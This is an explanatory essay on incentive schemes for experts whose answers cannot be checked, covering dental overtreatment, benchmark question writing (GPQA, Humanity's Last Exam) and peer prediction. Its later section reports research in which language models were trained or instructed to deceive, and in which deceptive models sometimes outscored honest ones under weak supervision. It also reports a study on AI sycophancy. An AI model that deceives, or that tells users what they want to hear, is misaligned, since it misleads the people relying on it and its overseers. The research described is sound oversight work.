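Fifty of the 180 dentists (28%) recommended fillings. Each proposed between one and six, at an average cost of 535 Swiss francs, and together they named 13 different teeth. Insurance cannot explain these recommendations, because adults in Switzerland pay for most dental care themselves. Some of the 50 may have been careless rather than dishonest, although the four advisers thought the case left hardly any room for error.

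Dentists with more free time were more likely to recommend fillings. Dentists who recommended them could offer an appointment within 6.2 working days on average, compared with 9.8 for those who did not. This fits the economic explanation that a dentist with an empty hour gains from any treatment that brings in more than it costs. A dentist's general price level made no significant difference. However, dentists whom patients rate poorly may also have more free appointments.

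Neither experiment measures how often experts do too little. Gottschalk and colleagues considered it unethical to test this, because a patient who needed treatment would have had to go without it during the study. The experiments therefore can't show whether undertreatment is as common among real experts as it was among students.

### When the customer never sees an outcome

Liability requires an outcome that the customer can observe and, in a dispute, prove. Even repairs do not fully meet this condition. A badly repaired car may run for a month, so the guarantee has to last longer than that. But a longer guarantee also covers damage the garage didn't cause, and it gives the owner less reason to look after the car. In medicine, good treatment sometimes fails, and a patient cannot prove to a court that the pain is still there.

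Someone who pays for an answer to a physics question may never see a result that shows whether it was right. The owner of a car that wasn't repaired enough can at least see that it doesn't run, but a layperson who pays for a careful calculation and receives a plausible guess may be quite satisfied. If the answer predicts a measurement or is used to design a machine, the payer can wait and judge the expert by what happens, as some institutions do.

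The payer can still ask to see the physicist's notes and calculations, a kind of verifiability that makes it harder to bill for work that nobody did. But a layperson cannot tell from the notes whether the question needed a longer calculation, and students in the laboratory did no better with verifiability alone than with no protection.

**Separating diagnosis from treatment.** A doctor who doesn't sell drugs has less to gain from prescribing too many. Gottschalk and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Lu in which doctors at Chinese hospitals wrote more expensive prescriptions for insured patients than for uninsured ones, but only when the doctors received a share of the sales. Separation raises costs when diagnosis and repair overlap, because a mechanic who has taken a gearbox apart to find the fault can mend it more cheaply than a second mechanic who has to start again.

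A payer could similarly ask one physicist how much work a question needs and hire another to do it, so that the first has no reason to exaggerate. But this addresses overtreatment, while the lay payer's main worry is a physicist who does too little. The second physicist could still guess, and the first would have no financial reason to assess the question carefully.

**Second opinions.** A garage that exaggerates a fault risks losing the job to a competitor. Suppose it can earn $10 by billing honestly for a cheap repair, or $40 by doing the same repair and billing for an expensive one. Lying is then more profitable only if more than a quarter of customers accept the false diagnosis without going elsewhere. Second opinions cannot eliminate lying completely, because if no garage lied, customers would stop paying for them, and lying would become profitable again.

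If garages can set their prices freely, some may instead specialise in cheap repairs and send customers with serious faults to a competitor. These garages gain nothing by exaggerating, because a customer who hears that the fault is serious will leave. But owners of cars with serious faults then pay for two diagnoses. In the example, this arrangement can arise if a diagnosis costs the customer less than $20.

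The experimental evidence on second opinions is mixed. Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2016), in *Second Opinions in Markets for Expert Services*, found in the laboratory that second opinions can reduce overtreatment. In Zurich, the patient told half the dentists that he had also sent his X-ray to a website where dentists give free advice and was waiting for a reply. Of these dentists, 27% recommended a filling, compared with 29% of the rest, and the difference was not significant. The website offered only diagnoses, so these dentists did not risk losing the treatment to whoever gave the second opinion. They may also have assumed that a patient with two conflicting diagnoses would not know which to believe.

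The theoretical results on second opinions also assume that the garage is liable if the car doesn't run. Second opinions can therefore make up for a customer's inability to verify the work, but they do not replace liability. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, when customers can neither verify the work nor hold the expert liable, being able to visit several experts is not enough to restore honest treatment.

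A car owner who hears two different diagnoses can try the cheaper repair and see whether the car starts, but a layperson who hears two different answers to a physics question has to decide which physicist to believe. Most of the people who had to choose between an expert and a charlatan chose the charlatan. Two physicists who agree may both have done the calculation or both guessed the answer that sounds most plausible, and paying them for matching answers would reward them in either case.

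## Specialists paid to write exam questions

A payer who can't tell whether two physicists agree because they know the answer or because they guessed can give the same question to clever people from other fields. If the outsiders reach the same answer, the question probably took no special knowledge. If the physicists agree and the outsiders mostly get it wrong, the physicists' agreement probably comes from knowledge.

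David Rein and colleagues used this idea in 2023 to build GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry for testing AI models. They hired specialists to write questions in their own fields, each with a key, the answer the writer considers correct. The researchers couldn't check most of the keys themselves, so they had two other specialists in the field and three skilled non-specialists with full web access answer each question.

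A writer received a base fee, a bonus when the other specialists chose the answer the writer had marked correct, and another bonus when the non-specialists did not. The base fee paid for the writer's time regardless of the question's quality. The first bonus rewarded clear wording and an answer that other specialists could confirm, and the second rewarded difficulty.

### Why the writer needs both bonuses

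As a hypothetical example, suppose the writer gets a base fee of $20, plus $20 for each of the two specialists who chooses the keyed answer and $10 for each of the three non-specialists who doesn't. If the question is hard but sound, specialists choose the keyed answer 80% of the time and non-specialists 30%. These rates are 10% and 20% if the key is wrong, and 95% and 90% if the question is easy. A hard but sound question then earns the writer an average of $20 + 2 × $20 × 0.8 + 3 × $10 × 0.7 = $73.

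| Payment rule | Sound, hard question | Wrong key | Easy question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee and specialist bonus | $52 | $24 | $58 |
| Fee and non-specialist bonus | $41 | $44 | $23 |
| Fee and both bonuses | $73 | $48 | $61 |
| Fee and a single $100 bonus, paid only if both specialists choose the keyed answer and at least two non-specialists don't | $70 | $21 | $23 |

If writers received only the specialist bonus, they would earn the most from easy questions. If they received only the non-specialist bonus, they would earn the most from questions with wrong answer keys, because hardly anyone chooses a wrong answer that only the writer believes in. With both bonuses, they earn the most from questions that are sound and hard.

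The margin is thin, though. A writer who can produce two easy questions in the time one hard one takes earns $122 instead of $73. The single bonus in the last row fixes this, since two easy questions would then bring in only about $45. *QuALITY* (2021), a dataset of questions about long texts, used this kind of rule. Its writers earned $12.50 per text, plus a $1.20 bonus for each question if most checkers agreed with the key, most found the question answerable and unambiguous, and most people who had to answer in a hurry got it wrong. Writers averaged 4.2 bonuses per text, which brought their average pay to $17.54.

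The non-specialists also need a reason to try. If they earned a flat fee, they could guess, and writers would collect the difficulty bonus for easy questions. GPQA therefore offered non-specialists large bonuses for correct answers. They spent over 35 minutes per question on average, according to a post on NYU's website by one of the dataset's makers.

Throughout the scheme, an answer counts as correct if it matches the key. Suppose a chemist writing a question knows of a recent result that overturns the textbook answer, and most colleagues have missed it. At the rates above, the chemist earns $73 for putting the textbook answer in the key and $48 for putting the true one. Paying for agreement generally has this weakness, so the scheme is incentive compatible only when the writer expects other specialists to find the true answer.

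### How many GPQA keys were wrong

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that specialists chose the answer marked correct 65% of the time and non-specialists 34%. Guessing would have given 25%. The questions therefore separated specialists from non-specialists who could search the web.

The makers read the specialists' responses to find out why 35% disagreed with the key. In a quarter of these cases, the specialist admitted or described a mistake of their own. Counting those cases as agreement raises the agreement rate to 74%, so the NYU post concludes that up to 26% of the questions may be faulty. The true figure could be lower, because specialists can get a sound question wrong without noticing, or higher, because two specialists can agree on a wrong answer.

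The answer marked correct can still be right when the question is faulty. One physics question attributed to a quantum state a property that only a quantum channel (a rule for how states change) can have. The second specialist to check it pointed this out, but the makers allowed only one revision, after the first specialist's check. The question also contained a wrong formula, but a physicist who contacted the makers could still tell which option was right from the mathematical conditions the answer had to satisfy.

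The makers also released a stricter selection of 198 questions, GPQA Diamond. It includes a question only if most non-specialists failed it and either both specialists chose the keyed answer or one did and the other made a demonstrable mistake. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), other specialists reviewed all 198 and disagreed with the question writers on seven, or 3.5%. One of the original specialists had already expressed doubts about several of these. The new specialists might have found more errors if they had solved the questions from scratch instead of reviewing worked solutions based on the writers' explanations.

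### Prizes for questions that AI models fail

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI models, held a contest to collect the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). They divided a $500,000 prize pool, awarding $5,000 to each of the 50 best questions and $500 to each of the next 500 (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). Anyone whose question they accepted could also become a co-author of the paper.

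Current AI models had to fail a question before its writer could submit it. Every model tested had to get a short-answer question wrong, but one could get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed. Writers made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through to human reviewers. An earlier scheme, described in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (2022), paid writers $2 per question and another $1 if the question fooled the model.

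The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields. In the first round, one to three of them graded each question and suggested improvements. In the second, organisers and reviewers chose which questions to accept. They looked for questions that were precise, unambiguous and hard to look up. But the instructions did not require reviewers to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes, so a reviewer could approve a question without knowing whether the answer supplied with it was right.

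This is a problem because a wrong key also makes AI models fail. If the answer to a question is 15 and the writer has entered 12, a model that answers 15 is marked wrong. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts, or 3,500, had a wrong key and no model made the same mistake as the writer, all 3,500 would get through. About 13,000 got through in total, so more than a quarter of those would have a wrong key.

Better models increase the share of wrong questions among those that get through. In the example, 9,500 of the 13,000 questions are sound. If the models could solve another 6,000 of these, only 3,500 sound questions would be left, and half the questions that got through would be wrong.

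The rule also gives writers a financial reason not to correct a mistake. A writer who rechecks the calculation and finds that the answer is really 15 may still win $5,000 by leaving the answer key at 12, but correcting it means withdrawing the question, because the models can solve it. The physicist whose judge prefers the wrong answer faces the same incentive, and in both cases a larger prize increases the money an expert gives up by being honest.

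Probably few writers did this knowingly, especially since their names and institutions were attached to their questions. But a writer who never rechecked an answer got the same result. Rejection by several good models is a reason to recheck an answer, but here it was the condition for entering the contest. The prizes also paid for little checking. Divided among the 13,000 questions that reached reviewers, the pool comes to about $38 per question, or 23 minutes of work at the roughly $100 an hour that GPQA paid.

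### FutureHouse's audit and the makers' reply

In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, audited the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse used independent specialists and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature, and found that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse released a smaller set of vetted questions.

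Ríos traces the errors to the rule that models had to fail each question. The short reviews must have contributed too, since a reviewer who solved each question could have caught many of the wrong answer keys that the rule let through.

The makers replied in the *Nature* version of their paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). In their own review of a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions, several reviewers considered each question and its writer could respond. This gave a disagreement rate of about 18%. When they counted every question to which even one reviewer objected, the rate rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result. In several cases, only one reviewer knew of the decades-old paper or basic concept that settled the matter.

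They also argued that some questions draw on the writer's own experiments, which outsiders can't look up. Other questions, they said, ask for the most plausible of the listed options, but some outside reviewers had looked for support for the answer as if the question were open-ended.

These are fair objections to treating every contradiction as an error. But if an answer rests on a writer's unpublished experiment, neither the payer nor anyone else can tell whether it is right. Letting the writer respond is useful because the writer may know the subject best, but the writer also has a prize and a co-authorship at stake. Even by the makers' lower figure, nearly one in five of these answers was in dispute.

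The makers estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole exam. They recruited students from leading American universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full, used the results to remove or revise similar faulty questions, and then repeated this with a new sample.

### Corrections and a second audit

After the release, the makers offered rewards to anyone who found a serious error in a question or answer. Scale AI announced that only the first person to report an error would be paid for it. The bounty gave outsiders a financial reason to check the answer keys, something the contest had not given the question writers. In January 2026 the makers announced HLE-Rolling, a version that they would update regularly with corrections and new questions.

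A month later, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported an audit of all 2,500 questions by the Chinese company Alibaba. Outside specialists first assessed each question, its answer and the writer's reasoning. AI models then attempted the question eight times, and Alibaba's specialists made the final decision. If a question could be fixed, two independent teams proposed repairs. The auditors accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

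Some repairs corrected only the writer's reasoning or the notation, so they don't show that three-quarters of the answers were wrong. Among the mathematics questions that failed the first check, 60% of the answers were right and 37% were wrong. In biology and medicine, 59% were right and 38% were wrong. In physics, fewer than 30% were clearly right, but the auditors couldn't settle most of the others.

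One error was in a question about a technique for speeding up AI models, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. The question asked what share of the draft would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was less than all of it, on the grounds that computer chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to all of it, as the method's theory implies. The question's writer may have been drawing on practical experience, but a model that answered from the theory would have been marked wrong.

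Seven AI models also scored between 30 and 40 percentage points higher on text-only items after the auditors corrected the question or answer, as one would expect if wrong answer keys had been lowering their scores. The evidence isn't fully independent, because the auditors had seen models' answers when they decided which keys were wrong.

### How much the pay explains

| Who checked | Questions | Share in dispute |
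|---|---|---|
| GPQA's own specialists | All GPQA questions before filtering | Up to 26% |
| *FindTheFlaws* | 198 in GPQA Diamond | 3.5% |
| HLE's makers | Sample from all subjects | 15.4% |
| HLE's makers, several reviewers per question | Biology, chemistry and health subset | 18% |
| FutureHouse | 321 in chemistry and biology | About 29% |

Before filtering, GPQA's answer keys look no more accurate than HLE's. The comparison is rough, because GPQA's 26% is an upper estimate and comes from people answering without seeing the key, while FutureHouse compared keys with published research. HLE's questions had also already passed a review. Still, the figures are no evidence that GPQA's bonuses made its writers much more accurate. Nobody has tested this by having the same specialists write questions under both schemes.

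The large difference between GPQA Diamond and everything else comes from selection. GPQA's makers had already paid two specialists to answer each question, so they could use those answers both to set the writer's bonus and to discard doubtful questions. HLE's makers had reviewers' opinions of each question, but for most they had no independent answer to compare with the key.

GPQA and HLE spent similar amounts per question. According to the NYU post, GPQA cost about $120,000 in total, and each question took roughly two hours of work: half an hour for the writer, half an hour for the two specialists and an hour for the three non-specialists. At almost $100 an hour, that is about $200 per question. HLE's prize pool also works out at $200 for each of its 2,500 published questions, but all of it went to writers, whereas GPQA spent about three-quarters of its paid time on checking.

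GPQA Diamond leaves out more than half of the 448 questions, including sound ones that a specialist happened to get wrong. Its selection rule would also exclude most questions that only the writer can answer, which HLE deliberately sought.

At GPQA's rates, having two specialists answer each of HLE's published questions would have cost about $125,000, a quarter of the prize pool. The real cost would probably have been higher, because many of the questions take longer than 15 minutes to solve, and for some it may be hard to find even one other specialist who knows the answer.

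## Paying experts for agreement with other experts

Under the GPQA bonuses, a question writer could lose money for being right where the textbook is wrong. *Peer prediction* is meant to compare experts with each other without punishing one who has found something unexpected. It pays each expert according to how well their answer predicts the other experts' answers. The payer doesn't have to understand the answers or ever learn which are correct.

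Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed the method for product reviews and similar evaluations. In their example, half the products are good and half are bad. Buyers like a good product 85% of the time and a bad one 45% of the time, so 65% of experiences are favourable. A disappointed buyer should conclude that the product is probably bad, but that the next buyer still has a 54% chance of liking it. If the website paid for matching the next review, the disappointed buyer would expect to earn more from a favourable review than from an honest one.

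Miller and colleagues instead turn each review into a forecast of the next one, and pay the reviewer for the forecast by a proper scoring rule. An unfavourable review becomes a forecast that the next review has a 54% chance of being favourable, and a favourable review becomes a forecast of 71%. A disappointed buyer believes the chance is 54%, so an honest review has the higher expected score. Under the logarithmic rule, which pays the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, an honest review has an expected score of −0.69 and a false one −0.75. The buyer only has to trust the website to do the calculation properly. Honesty is the buyer's best choice if the next reviewer is honest too, which makes honesty an equilibrium.

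The website needs these percentages, perhaps from past reviews. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removed this requirement by also asking people to predict how others will answer. An answer earns points if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of physicists give an unorthodox answer, and all the physicists predicted 20%. The unorthodox answer then earns log(30/20), or 0.41 points, and the orthodox one earns log(70/80), or −0.13. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

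This helps honest minorities because people reasonably treat their own opinion as some evidence that others share it, so they expect it to be more common than everyone else predicts. Prelec shows that telling the truth maximises the expected score even for people who think they are in the minority, although the guarantee requires a very large group.

### What two physicists earn

A more recent form of the payment is

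log P(other's answer | mine) − log P(other's answer).

The first term uses the probability of the other expert's answer after mine is known, and the second uses its probability before. I gain points if my answer raised that probability and lose points if it lowered it. My answer doesn't affect the second term, so my incentives are the same as under Miller and colleagues' logarithmic rule.

Suppose two physicists answer yes-or-no questions, and "yes" is correct half the time. If they do the work, each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They match on 82% of questions, because both are right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. When the payer puts these figures into the formula, a match earns log(0.82/0.5), or 0.49 points, and a mismatch earns log(0.18/0.5), or −1.02.

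| What the physicists do | How often they match | Average points for each |
|---|---|---|
| Both do the work | 82% | 0.22 |
| One does the work, the other guesses | 50% | −0.26 |
| Both give the popular intuition | 100% | 0.49 |

Suppose the payer turns points into wages at $50 a point and adds a flat $52 so that nobody owes money, and the work costs each physicist $20. If both work, each earns $63 and keeps $43. A physicist who guesses while the other works earns $39. So working pays better, provided the other physicist works. Miller and colleagues prove that a large enough payment per point can cover any fixed cost of effort, and that adding a flat amount doesn't change anyone's incentives.

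A physicist's pay also depends on whether the partner does the work. If one works and the other guesses, both lose the same number of points, and the one who worked has also spent $20.

### When a shared hunch pays more than work

If both physicists write down the answer a layperson would think of first, they always match, and each earns $77 without doing any work. If that popular answer is right half the time, a physicist who starts working while the other keeps giving the popular answer matches only half the time and is left with $19. Giving the popular answer is therefore also an equilibrium, and it pays better than the honest one. The physicists don't have to talk to each other, since both can guess the popular answer.

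The payer could recalculate the probabilities from the answers that come in, but this makes things worse. Once the payer sees that the two always match, P(other's answer | mine) rises to 1, and each match earns log 2, or 0.69 points. Recalculating does work against physicists who answer "yes" to everything, because the payer would then expect "yes" in any case and a match would earn nothing. Several later schemes apply this principle by comparing answers to many questions and subtracting the agreement that would have occurred anyway. They fail when the answer suggested by the shared cue changes from question to question, as it does with a popular intuition.

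Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, show that the problem is general. Their main example is students who mark each other's essays. Judging an essay properly takes time, but anyone can quickly see how long it is and how many grammatical mistakes it has. If all the students base their marks on these cues, their marks will agree closely.

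To prove this, suppose that careful reading and a quick glance produce marks with exactly the same statistical pattern, so that students who read carefully agree as often as students who glance. A scheme that uses only the marks must pay both groups the same. Careful reading takes more effort, so every student is better off if they all glance. Therefore, for any scheme that relies only on experts' reports, needs no advance knowledge of the probabilities and works for any group of three or more, there are situations in which everyone is worse off doing honest work than following a shared cue.

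Honest work can still pay better than following the cue if careful experts agree much more often than careless ones. Gao and colleagues cite three studies in which people reported truthfully and a fourth in which they coordinated on uninformative answers.

Miller and colleagues had already suggested defences against collusion. The payer can choose whom to compare with whom only after the answers are in, which makes private deals harder but doesn't help against a hunch that everyone shares. With at least three experts, the payer can also make them pay for one another's scores, so that the total stays constant. A group that follows the shared hunch then earns no more than an honest group, but each member still saves the $20 that the work would have cost.

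### Checking a few answers against the truth

If someone trustworthy can check an occasional answer, the payer can reward correct answers directly. Gao and colleagues asked whether peer prediction is still useful on the questions that nobody checks, compared with paying a flat fee.

Suppose each of the two physicists receives $1,000 for a correct answer on a checked question and nothing for a wrong one. Working on a question costs a physicist $20 and raises the chance of being right from 50% to 90%, which adds $400 to the expected pay if the question is checked. If unchecked questions pay a flat fee, checking 5% of questions is enough to cover the cost of the work, whatever the other physicist does.

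If the payer uses peer prediction on the unchecked questions, a physicist who works while the other follows the popular intuition also gives up $38 on each of those questions, because their answers match less often. The payer now has to check 13% of questions before working is worthwhile for a physicist when the other follows the intuition. Checking 8% is enough to make honest work by both physicists pay better than both following the intuition, but following it remains an equilibrium because neither gains by being the only one to switch.

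Gao and colleagues prove that flat pay needs no more checks than any peer-prediction scheme of this general type that they knew of. They ignored the cost of the rewards because they had grades and points in mind.

Peer prediction may still be useful for spreading a few checks over many people. Gao and colleagues describe a scheme by de Alfaro and colleagues (2015) that puts students in layers. Teaching assistants check the marks given by the top layer, those marks are used to check the next layer's, and so on down. The top layer has good reason to be honest, so the layer below does too, and honesty becomes the only equilibrium. For the scheme to work, every student has to know which layer they are in.

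### Jurors who would otherwise vote at random

Some payers have no trusted evaluator. *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors*, by Caragiannis and Schwartzbach, studies anonymous online jurors who don't care how a dispute ends. Jurors like these can vote at random and still get paid if the fee is flat. Kleros, an online service that has reportedly settled over a thousand disputes, therefore pays jurors for voting with the majority.

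In one version of the model, a well-informed juror who makes an effort worth *x* reaches the right conclusion with probability 1 − *e*^(−*x*)/2. This is 50% with no effort and approaches 100% as effort increases. Suppose jurors receive a payment *w* if they vote with the majority. If *w* is 2 or less, they make no effort, because effort worth *x* raises the chance of being right by less than *x*/2 and so raises the expected payment by less than *x*. If *w* is 3 and the majority is almost sure to be right, a juror does best to make an effort worth 0.41, and is then right two-thirds of the time. A hundred such jurors, voting independently, will almost always reach the correct verdict.

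But Caragiannis and Schwartzbach prove that, whatever the payments, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody makes any effort. Every equilibrium in which the verdict is usually right also has a mirror image in which it is usually wrong. In the mirror image, the jurors study the evidence just as carefully but vote against their conclusions, so they agree just as often and earn just as much.

The researchers simulated 100 jurors over 50 rounds to see which equilibrium the jurors might reach. In the first round, the jurors voted honestly and worked hard enough for a well-informed juror to be right 82% of the time. In later rounds, they chose whatever would have paid best given the latest votes. Payments above a certain level led to reliably correct verdicts if enough jurors were well informed. If most were misinformed, meaning that studying a case made their judgement worse, the same payments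 led to reliably wrong verdicts. When the jurors instead made little effort in the first round, the verdicts stayed close to random.

Lazy voters are more of a problem when they all guess the same way. Chen and Golab (2026), in *A Tunable Incentive Mechanism for Binary Aggregation Without Verification*, consider voters who are rewarded for siding with the majority and penalized for opposing it. In one case with two equally likely answers, five lazy voters all give the same answer, and six honest voters are each right 55% of the time. The lazy voters end up in the minority only if all six honest voters oppose them, so they are in the majority about 98% of the time, compared with 52% for an honest voter.

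In this case, no ratio of reward to penalty made honest voting both worthwhile and at least as profitable as lazy voting. In another case, where four of the ten voters were lazy and honest voters were right 90% of the time, adjusting the ratio achieved both. Chen and Golab assume throughout that the lazy voters are a minority and don't collude.

### Paying for matching rankings

Simple payment for agreement gives a disappointed buyer a reason to write a favourable review, because most reviews are favourable and the buyer expects the next one to be too. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, avoid this by asking experts for rankings. For example, if five theories might explain an experiment, each physicist ranks them from most to least plausible. The payer compares each physicist's ranking with a randomly chosen colleague's and pays for each of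 the ten pairs of theories that both put in the same order.

Chen and colleagues assume that, before looking at the evidence, nobody has a reason to expect it to favor one theory over another. A physicist who then finds theory A more plausible than theory B must think a colleague is more likely to agree than disagree, even if the evidence is weak. Reporting B as more plausible than A could only lower the chance of matching the colleague's answer.

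This scheme requires less than most earlier ones. The payer doesn't need to know probabilities, and the experts don't make predictions. The experts may know far more than their rankings reveal, and some may be much better than others. They can also care about more than their average pay, because an honest ranking gives them at least as good a chance of earning any given amount or more as a dishonest one. They can rank only some of the items, or name only the best few.

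Each expert must still be more likely to order two items correctly than incorrectly, and their errors must be independent. The assumption that no theory is favoured in advance fails if a popular intuition favours theory A. A physicist who finds evidence against A may then earn more by keeping quiet about it. The experts could also agree on every pair by listing the theories alphabetically. Chen and colleagues exclude this kind of coordination when they prove that honesty pays at least as well as the alternatives.

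They tested the scheme on simulated rankings and on an existing dataset of people's sushi preferences. Its payments tracked the quality of the rankings more closely than those of the other schemes did. This shows that the payments can measure quality, but not how experts would behave if their income depended on the payments.

### AI models scored by a much smaller model

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models. Each comparison involves three roles:

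- The **source** is the model whose answer earns the score.
- The **target** is another model that has answered the same question.
- The **predictor** is a third model, possibly a much weaker one, that estimates how likely the target was to write the answer it wrote. It does this once without seeing the source's answer and once after reading it.

The source's score is the difference between the two log probabilities, as in the physicists' case. The models take turns as source and target. A target gets no score, but the models answer without being told which role each answer will have, so the incentive to answer well applies every time. The predictor can also be scored on the accuracy of its own probabilities, although the experiments didn't do this.

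A language model can assign a probability to any text, so the answers can be arguments of several hundred words. Before each estimate, the predictor gets the models' answers to three earlier questions. A well-informed source can be useful even when the target is wrong, because someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will make mistakes.

The first theorem applies when the models and predictors all agree on how likely each combination of answers is, though the payer doesn't have to know these probabilities. Under this condition, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays any of them more. The proof uses the fact that when everyone is honest, a source's average score is the mutual information between its answer and the target's, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other. A model that distorts its answer according to some rule can lose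 information about the target's answer but cannot add any.

The two physicists nevertheless earned more from the popular intuition than from honest work. The theorem doesn't cover their case, because it assumes each model has only one piece of private information, its own answer, and treats every other strategy as a distortion of that answer. The popular intuition is a second piece of information. Gao and colleagues made this objection to earlier schemes in 2016.

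The theorem also does not rule out errors, because a model counts as honest if it gives its own answer, even a wrong one. It does not rule out consistent lies either. If all the models swapped "yes" and "no", and the predictor knew about the swap, they would earn exactly what honest models earn.

**The second theorem.** Here the models and predictors may disagree about the probabilities, as long as their beliefs come from the same population and differ by a limited amount. With enough of them, honesty is approximately an equilibrium, which means that no model can gain more than a small amount *ε* by lying. The scheme now averages the predictors' probabilities before taking logarithms. The number of models and the number of predictors must each be at least

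(16(*I* + *L*)/*ε*) × log((*I* + *L*)/*ε* + *A*/*δ*).

*I* limits how much one answer can change the log probability of another, and *L* limits how far two participants' log probabilities for the same answer can differ. *A* is the number of possible answers, and *δ* is the chance that the guarantee fails. For a four-option question with *I* and *L* both equal to 1, *ε* equal to 0.1 and *δ* equal to 5%, the formula requires about 1,470 models and the same number of predictors. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem gives no guarantee for the small groups in the experiments, which often had four models and one predictor.

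### What the training achieved

Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 subjects and hid the correct answers from the scoring scheme. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. To repair the model, they used answers from four copies of Llama, one of which they had instructed to deceive. The only predictor was SmolLM-135M, about a sixtieth of Llama's size. They then trained the damaged model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs.

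This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on quality ratings, whether the ratings came from the same tiny model or from a judge with 7 billion parameters. The damaged model had presumably kept most of its knowledge, so the experiment is better evidence that peer prediction can restore honesty than that it can teach a model something new.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers measured how well the scores separated honest answers from deceptive ones. The answering models had 2, 8 and 27 billion parameters, and the predictors had from 0.135 to 7 billion. The separation improved as the gap in size grew, and the method still worked with answering models over 100 times larger than the predictor. Quality ratings did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size.

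Qiu and colleagues attribute this to how much the predictor depends on the source. A predictor that can solve the problem itself gains little from another answer, but a weak one has to rely on the source. An honest answer therefore helps the weak predictor a lot, and a deceptive one does it more damage.

Strong predictors can therefore be a poor choice. In a separate comparison, the researchers measured the correlation between each method's scores and whether the answers were correct:

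| Size of predictor or judge | Peer prediction | Quality ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest predictor, correct answers tended to score lower than wrong ones. Results also varied by subject. Average scores rose with average accuracy in mathematics (correlation 0.80) and physics (0.75), were almost unrelated to it in the humanities (0.02), and fell as accuracy rose in general knowledge (−0.56). Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several predictors on a small set of questions with known answers, which requires the payer to have some ground truth.

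### Experts who are wrong together

The experiments only partly tested collusion. Qiu and colleagues varied the number of deceptive models in a group of four. With a 7-billion-parameter predictor, the deceptive models earned more than the honest ones once they made up half the group. With a 0.36-billion-parameter predictor, the honest models still earned more when the group was evenly split, but the results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

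To check whether the method simply rewards resemblance to the majority, the researchers tested three honest and three deceptive models from different developers. The scores still separated the two groups, even though neither was a majority. The results were similar for a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback.

However, the deceptive models in the main tests each had instructions to write something false but convincing. They had no way to agree on the same falsehood, whereas the physicists agreed by following the popular intuition. The researchers also didn't isolate questions on which all the honest models believed the same wrong answer, and they acknowledge that their theorems don't cover collusion.

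AI models often make the same errors. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten AI agents bet on the answers to questions. Their error rate averaged 44%, so if their errors had been independent, all ten would have been wrong on about one question in 3,700. Instead, the agents tended to all be right or all be wrong together. When all the agents give the same wrong answer, paying them for agreement rewards that answer.

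In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) compared a model only with itself to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. They gave the model true-or-false questions along with a user's opinion, and had it answer each question several times. Each time, it also predicted how often "true" would appear among its answers. They then used Prelec's formula to calculate the reward for training.

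Before training, the model changed its answer under pressure from the user 23% of the time, compared with 4% afterwards. Its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%, although the training used no answer key. The model could often produce the right answer already but had switched to a wrong one when the user pushed back. Mytsyk and colleagues point out that the scheme elicits the model's own belief, which may differ from the truth. If that belief is wrong, the model's repeated answers share the mistake, and the reward does nothing to correct it.

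## Paying by scoring rule and random check

Peer prediction rewards a shared mistake because the payer never compares an answer with the truth. For some very large questions, one small comparison is enough to fix this. *Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) showed how a payer with little computing power can buy the answer to a huge calculation from an expert with much more. A *rational proof* is a payment scheme in which the expert earns the most on average by giving the true answer. The payer doesn't verify that the answer is right, as they would with an ordinary proof, but trusts it because any other answer would have earned the expert less on average.

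### Counting the settings of a row of switches

Suppose *n* switches control a lamp, and a formula says which settings light it. The payer wants to know how many of the 2^*n* settings do. Testing one setting is easy, but 20 switches have 1,048,576 settings and 100 switches have about 10^30. The scheme has three steps:

1. The expert states a count. The payer divides it by 2^*n* to get a fraction *r*.
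2. The payer tosses a coin for each switch and tests the resulting setting. Let *y* be 1 if the lamp lights and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The payer treats *r* as a forecast of *y* and applies the Brier rule, paying 1 − (*r* − *y*)² times the maximum payment.

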